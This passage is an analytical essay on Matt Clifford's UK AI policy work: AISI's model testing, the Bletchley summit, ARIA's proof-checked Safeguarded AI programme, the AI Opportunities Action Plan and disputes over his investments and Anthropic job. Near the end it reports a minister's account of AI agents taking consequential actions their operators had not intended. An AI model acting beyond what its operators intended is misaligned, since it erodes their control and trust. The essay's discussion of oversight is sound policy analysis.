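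In more recent measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can break into AISI's hardest network. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, defenders will have only a few months to act on what AISI learns from early access.

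### Who and what the summit left out

The MP Dawn Butler told the committee that some organisations felt excluded. Press reports before the summit described a split between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical organisations worried about human extinction. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence with Clifford, said this split was "massively oversold" and pointed to the published list of civil society guests. The list reasonably answers the complaint about attendance, but it is little evidence of their influence, since only governments adopted the declaration and the testing statement named only governments and companies as participants.

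Clifford responded to the complaint that the summit gave too much weight to extreme risks. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers, arguing that a year is a long time in AI, and said that he counted bias as a safety risk. At one session, the taskforce's researchers had shown a model giving less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. But he also told the MPs that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) partly supports the critics. It mentions harms in housing, employment and justice, but its agenda for action is about frontier AI.

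Others suspected regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Clifford disagreed, telling the committee that anyone who builds something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. Small firms, which cannot afford to train such powerful models, would face none. This is a good answer to the fear that safety testing would crush small competitors, but exempting them does not stop companies that cooperate voluntarily from having some say in how strict the testing becomes.

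The voluntary approach has worked better than its legal weakness might suggest. Three years later, AISI still gets leading models before their release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Its staff may lose access if they criticise a company too harshly, but their tests will be less useful to the public if they are too gentle.

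### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

Clifford had a longer but less direct role at ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The government created it to fund research that will probably fail but would matter enormously if it succeeded. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* gives ARIA's budget as £800 million when he became the founding chair in 2022, and Clifford now calls it a £1.4 billion agency.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that ARIA accounts for about 1 percent of Britain's public research spending, and that he did not consider the other 99 percent broken. His concern was that academics need publications and citations to advance, which gives them good reason to choose safe, incremental projects. ARIA hires scientists as programme directors, lets them shape whole fields of work, and keeps the number of people who can veto their choices as small as possible. It also makes small "seed" grants for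 ideas outside a programme's main plan, and expects many of them to fail.

ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA can develop technology that the US military may later buy, but ARIA has no such customer, so its directors have to think early about who will take up their results. Startups that try to protect the public have the same difficulty, but ARIA can at least pay for research before anyone knows who will use it.

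This structure gives a chair little control over individual projects. Clifford led the board, Ilan Gur ran the agency as its first chief executive, and the programme directors chose the research. In the interview, Clifford credited Gur and the staff with turning ARIA into an organisation that learns from its own experiments. He could defend the agency's freedom to take risks, but its programmes are not evidence of what he would have funded himself.

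The programme closest to def/acc is Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, less than AISI receives in a year. David Dalrymple designed it, and Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024. The programme aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it.

Suppose an AI system schedules the power stations on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI then proposes a schedule, along with a proof that an overload is extremely unlikely in that model. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof, and the operator rejects any schedule whose proof fails. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so engineers can understand and trust the checker even if nobody understands the AI.

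However, the proof is only as reliable as the model. If the engineers forgot that power lines carry less current in a heatwave, a schedule could pass the check and still cause a blackout. Engineers can define an overload exactly, but nobody knows how to define harm as exactly for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything. The approach is therefore more promising for machinery and infrastructure than for general-purpose assistants.

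### Shield or groundwork for regulation?

Safeguarded AI is the clearest example here of what Clifford later called strengthening the shield. If the method works, it will protect people wherever operators adopt it, without anyone having to ban a technology. It also addresses the danger that the AI system itself may misbehave, which his five questions for founders largely missed.

The Bletchley summit belongs more on the side of regulation. It gave governments a common vocabulary, a plan for testing and a way to summarise the science, all of which a regulator would need, but it did not protect anyone directly. Clifford was not calling for new laws at the time. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI mostly makes existing problems bigger, so regulators need extra skills and staff more than new powers. His one exception was general-purpose AI, where he said the new institute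 could make a unique contribution.

AISI helps developers fix weaknesses in their models' safeguards and also measures what the models can do. When its staff find a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw, the public is better protected. Measuring how well a model can attack a network protects people only if somebody acts on the result, whether by securing the network, delaying the model or passing a law.

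Clifford told ChinaTalk that most governments need more state capacity than they have, "even if all you want to do in your framework is to regulate it". By state capacity he meant the expertise and organisation to get difficult things done, and he was surprised by how few countries had begun to build it for AI. State capacity is a stronger candidate for his "free lunch" than most defensive products, because a government that understands the models can better restrict them and defend against them.

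Clifford admitted that he had been playing "on easy mode", with new organisations, money and a prime minister's support. He thought that most failures in government come from a lack of clarity, vision or leadership, and that officials can achieve a great deal with all three. AISI has outlasted the premiership in which it was created, so its expertise did not depend on that prime minister's support alone. But companies first gave it access to their models voluntarily, and the Bletchley agreements gave no government the power to require it.

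## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the conflict-of-interest disputes

In July 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, gave Clifford another government job. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Clifford was to work out how Britain could build a competitive AI industry and get companies and public services to use the technology. He wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), and the government published it on 13 January 2025. Clifford owned shares in dozens of technology companies when he wrote the plan, and journalists were asking about his interests within two weeks of its publication.

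### Fifty recommendations

The plan has three parts. The first covers the computing power, data, skilled people and workable regulation that AI developers need. The second aims to get the public and private sectors to use AI. The third contains a single recommendation, to create a government unit to secure Britain a stake in the most advanced AI.

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He admitted that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but he thought Britain risked much more by preparing too little than too much, and called this an asymmetric bet. If progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still gain from today's tools and better infrastructure. If it continued, a country with no stake in AI would find the important decisions "made entirely outside our borders".

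His best-known target is for the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. But the plan also assumes that AI's computing needs will quadruple every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over five years. Relative to those needs, public capacity would shrink about fiftyfold. Clifford did not expect it to keep up, and wrote that publicly controlled compute would almost certainly be the smallest part of the national supply, alongside private data centres in Britain and agreements with allies.

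To attract the private data centres, he proposed AI Growth Zones, where the government would speed up planning approval and connections to clean power. He also wanted ministers to open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies. Under an approach he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale", departments would look for uses of AI, test them cheaply and use central funding to spread the ones that worked.

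The unit in the third part, UK Sovereign AI, would invest in companies, form joint ventures and offer them compute, data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford's models were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, a surprising choice because he admires Hayek, a critic of state economic planning.

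### What the government did with it

The government responded to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) in a companion volume published the same day. It agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations, agreed partially with two (on a licensed collection of British media and on visas for graduates), and answered the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation. Press reports often say, incorrectly, that ministers accepted all 50.

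Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser that day. Clifford was unpaid and reported to both Starmer and Kyle. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he would help carry out the plan, advise on attracting founders and act as an ambassador to leading AI companies. The appointment was for a year, but TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reported that he left at the end of July 2025, saying he wanted more time with his family.

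In January 2026 the government announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. The figures below come from DSIT's first-year report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and from an infographic on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.

| Recommendation | Official position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
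| Public compute | 21 exaFLOPs, up from 2 in 2024, with a target of 420 for 2030 |
| AI Growth Zones | Five named, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs attributed to them |
| Public data | Over £100 million for a National Data Library, and work under way on health and education data |
| Government adoption | AI assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, and 22 local authorities use a tool that writes up meetings |
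| Sovereign AI unit | Up to £500 million, with the main phase due to start in April |

The score of 38 is based on the government's own promises, many of which were only to "explore" or "scope" an idea. Progress was also uneven, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) raised the concern that the money had arrived faster than the means of using it. DSIT itself listed getting the Growth Zones "from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks.

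DSIT had not finished them when Andy Burnham's new government abolished it in July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers wanted to know what would happen to AI funding and strategy. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that a taskforce in the prime minister's office would direct AI strategy. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, one of the well-known people who had agreed to help with Clifford's def/acc cohort.

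### How much of the plan is defensive?

Only three of the fifty recommendations are mainly about protection. One is to keep funding AISI, including its research on how society can withstand AI's harmful effects. Another is to support assurance, meaning independent checks that an AI system works as its maker claims. The third is to reduce the security and environmental risks of data centres. A few others are partly protective, such as one to give regulators money to help them understand AI. The rest aim to add capacity, train people or speed up adoption.

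None of them funds pandemic detection, repairs to vulnerable software or tools against disinformation, though Clifford had asked founders to work on all three only eight months earlier. Kyle had asked for a plan about growth and adoption, which explains much of the gap. The plan does contain the best available answer to the main economic objection to def/acc, that markets supply too little protection for the public. Clifford suggests that the sovereign unit could make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists, to startups in new fields of AI. A government could also use these commitments to create a market for pathogen sensors, though Clifford did not propose this.

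On safety, he argued that good regulation helps growth because clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. He asked ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate frontier models, without damaging the trust AISI had built with AI companies. Ministers promised more than he had asked for, saying they would consult on a law covering the most powerful models and intended to make AISI a statutory body.

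Neither promise appears in the progress report a year later. The report does record £240 million for AISI, 30 frontier models tested and an £11 million assurance fund that had not yet opened for applications. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking in a letter to the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

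The government's next big package was much closer to def/acc. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. It also provided £70 million for a centre that searches for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and another £120 million for AISI. Clifford had left the adviser's job more than a year earlier, and the summer's AI incidents had given ministers their own reasons to fund such work.

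### Copyright, energy and caution

The fiercest objections were to the recommendation on text and data mining, the copying of large numbers of works so that software can learn from them. Clifford wanted British rules "at least as competitive" as the European Union's, which generally permit such copying unless the owner opts out. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, called the government's consultation "fixed" in favour of AI firms, according to *Revealed*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, a newsletter about money in politics. TechRepublic read the plan's wording to mean that creators' control over their work was not a priority.

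Clifford argued in the plan that legal uncertainty was hurting the creative industries as well as AI developers, and that the European system still leaves owners with control. He also proposed the licensed media collection so that British institutions could sell their archives to AI companies. By January 2026 twelve cultural institutions were piloting a marketplace of this kind, but the progress report left out the data mining reform.

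The plan paid too little attention to energy. Clifford did not estimate how much electricity the new data centres would need, and the government wanted the first Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, to grow to 500 megawatts. In a footnote, he assumed that chips would need a quarter as much power by 2030. If that means power for the same amount of work, expanding public compute twentyfold would still take five times as much electricity. Ministers responded with an AI Energy Council of energy and technology companies, and with sites near clean power. In their progress report, they count small nuclear reactors in North Wales as renewable power, but nuclear power is low-carbon, not renewable, and those reactors are still only planned.

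The broadest complaint was that the plan favoured growth over caution. Clifford wrote that the government must protect people from the most serious risks, but "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". If regulators remained too timid, he wanted ministers to consider a central body that could override a sector's rules to license trials of AI products. It would take on liability for the risks and could begin with small pilots. Liability would give the body a reason to be careful, but its mandate to promote innovation would also give it a reason to play down the harm. The government has since sought evidence on a milder version, the AI Growth Lab, which would supervise products that current rules hold back.

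Clifford's asymmetric bet weighed investing too little against investing too much, but left out the possibility of losing control of the technology. Events have since weakened the bet more than his critics did. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, described agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months. By December Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). The case for preparing remains strong, but it has to include more protection than the plan contained.

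### Clifford's investments, 2024 and 2025

DSIT's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), dates his work as lead reviewer of the plan from 22 July to 3 September 2024. The update log of DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) shows that the department first published the register on 10 October. The public therefore could not see his declared interests until five weeks after the review had officially ended, though still three months before the plan came out.

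The register listed his direct shareholdings, 43 by the newsletter's count, including Helsing, which makes military AI; the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells time on AI chips; and the AI firm Faculty. But Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed in January 2025 that some interests were missing. While he was writing the plan, Clifford sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI. EF also held about 12 percent of Accurx for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years selling messaging and booking software to the NHS.

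Clifford replied that the Hakluyt role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings and that he had never worked on any NHS policy related to Accurx. He left the fund's board the week the reporters began asking questions. According to the newsletter, he had told DSIT about these interests, and the department had left them out of the public register partly because it considered EF's investments commercially sensitive. If so, DSIT was mostly responsible for the omission. In March the newsletter obtained the full list under freedom of information law, which included EF stakes in 449 technology companies.

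Under the safeguards for his job as adviser, Clifford could make no new investments in AI, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure, and he had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. He also had to try to sell his Faculty shares, at no more than their price when he signed, and he had sold them by 24 February. Unless DSIT's top civil servant released him, he could not advise EF's AI companies until ten weeks after he left the job. This conflicted with his promise to advise every team in the def/acc cohort, whose programme was halfway through when the job began.

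However, these conditions applied only from 13 January, the day the plan came out, and the register lists none for the months when he was writing it. They were also designed for decisions about particular companies. A recommendation that the government buy more from startups might help hundreds of EF's companies slightly, and Clifford, as its author, could not recuse himself. EF's chief operating officer also sat on the board of the Startup Coalition, an industry group that was partly funded by Google and lobbied for the copyright exemption.

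Democracy for Sale did not show that Clifford had shaped any recommendation to suit a company he owned. Its criticism of the process was more persuasive. An unnamed industry source said that entrepreneurs should be involved, but that the government should not have let one investor write the policy and then accepted all of it the day it was published. Clifford said it was crucial to manage actual and perceived conflicts, and that DSIT's safeguards did so. Those safeguards could limit what he gained from the plan, but the government would have needed a second opinion to test his judgement.

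### Anthropic and ARIA, 2026

The second dispute was over a single company, Anthropic, which Clifford intended to join while remaining chair of ARIA. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July 2026. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote to Onwurah that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for public boards and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and other safeguards would stop ARIA's information from reaching the company.

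The job became public on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, Clifford would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. Anthropic told The Stack that he would join a policy and global affairs team of 70 and help it maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region". Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's impact. He also said that people everywhere want real agency over the technology and that Anthropic takes this seriously.

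Onwurah wrote to the government two days later. She described the post as a global lobbying role and said that keeping the ARIA chair would create "a clear conflict of interest" because so much ARIA-funded research involves AI. She asked how ministers would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic, even by accident, and whether any conflict was too large for recusal to solve.

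Recusal works well when a conflict is narrow. If Anthropic had applied to ARIA for a grant, Clifford could have left the meeting and let the rest of the board decide. But Anthropic could also gain from a grant to a team designing cheaper AI chips, or to a startup it might later want to buy. As chair, Clifford would miss much of the agency's work if he withdrew from every such decision, and would otherwise have to judge for himself where his employer's interests ended. He would also still know what he had learned in other meetings. These problems explain why Onwurah doubted that recusal was enough, though her letter did not spell them all out.

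Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go, but both accounts could be true. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted Onwurah as saying that "questions remain".

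McDonald's letter of 18 September let him stay as interim chair until 6 November, under five conditions:

- He would take no part in decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He would not use ARIA's information to help Anthropic, and ARIA would take care over what it shared.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- Nobody would use his position to promote Anthropic or help it raise money.
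- He would report any public stance by Anthropic that might conflict with his duties.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in them but asked officials to look at strengthening the process. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too large for recusal.

The harshest public criticism came from Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and work. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, he argued that British startups would now have to compete with a lobbyist who had made his contacts in a job where he was meant to champion them. Darling found Clifford's words about agency hollow, and considered it untenable for an Anthropic executive to see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might buy. Anthropic had bought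 at least four startups that year. Darling expected Clifford to remain as interim chair for six months, but the minister allowed only two.

Darling has a strong case on ARIA, which Clifford largely conceded by resigning. His case against the move to Anthropic is weaker. The Action Plan recommended partnerships with leading AI companies as well as support for British ones, so working for Anthropic does not contradict all of it. Darling wants a legal cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies affected by their work. Clifford joined Anthropic 13 months after he left Downing Street, so a one-year ban starting from that departure would not have stopped him, though one starting when he left ARIA would have. A longer wait would have made his inside knowledge less current, but it would not have erased his contacts.

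Darling also complained that more than a third of the government's "sovereign" AI funding had gone to companies with American owners. The House of Lords made a similar complaint about ARIA's American investment partners. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, replied that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

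The government does not appear to have named a new ARIA chair by early December, and the committee does not appear to have published any findings. Clifford's position at AISI, which tests Anthropic's models, is also unclear. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him in January as vice-chair of AISI's advisory board, but also as the prime minister's adviser, a post he had left five months earlier. McDonald's conditions covered only ARIA, and not the new biosecurity laboratory, for which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide up to £200 million in AI credits while Clifford was still interim chair. There is no evidence that he had any part in that agreement, but his job is now to handle relations with governments like Britain's.
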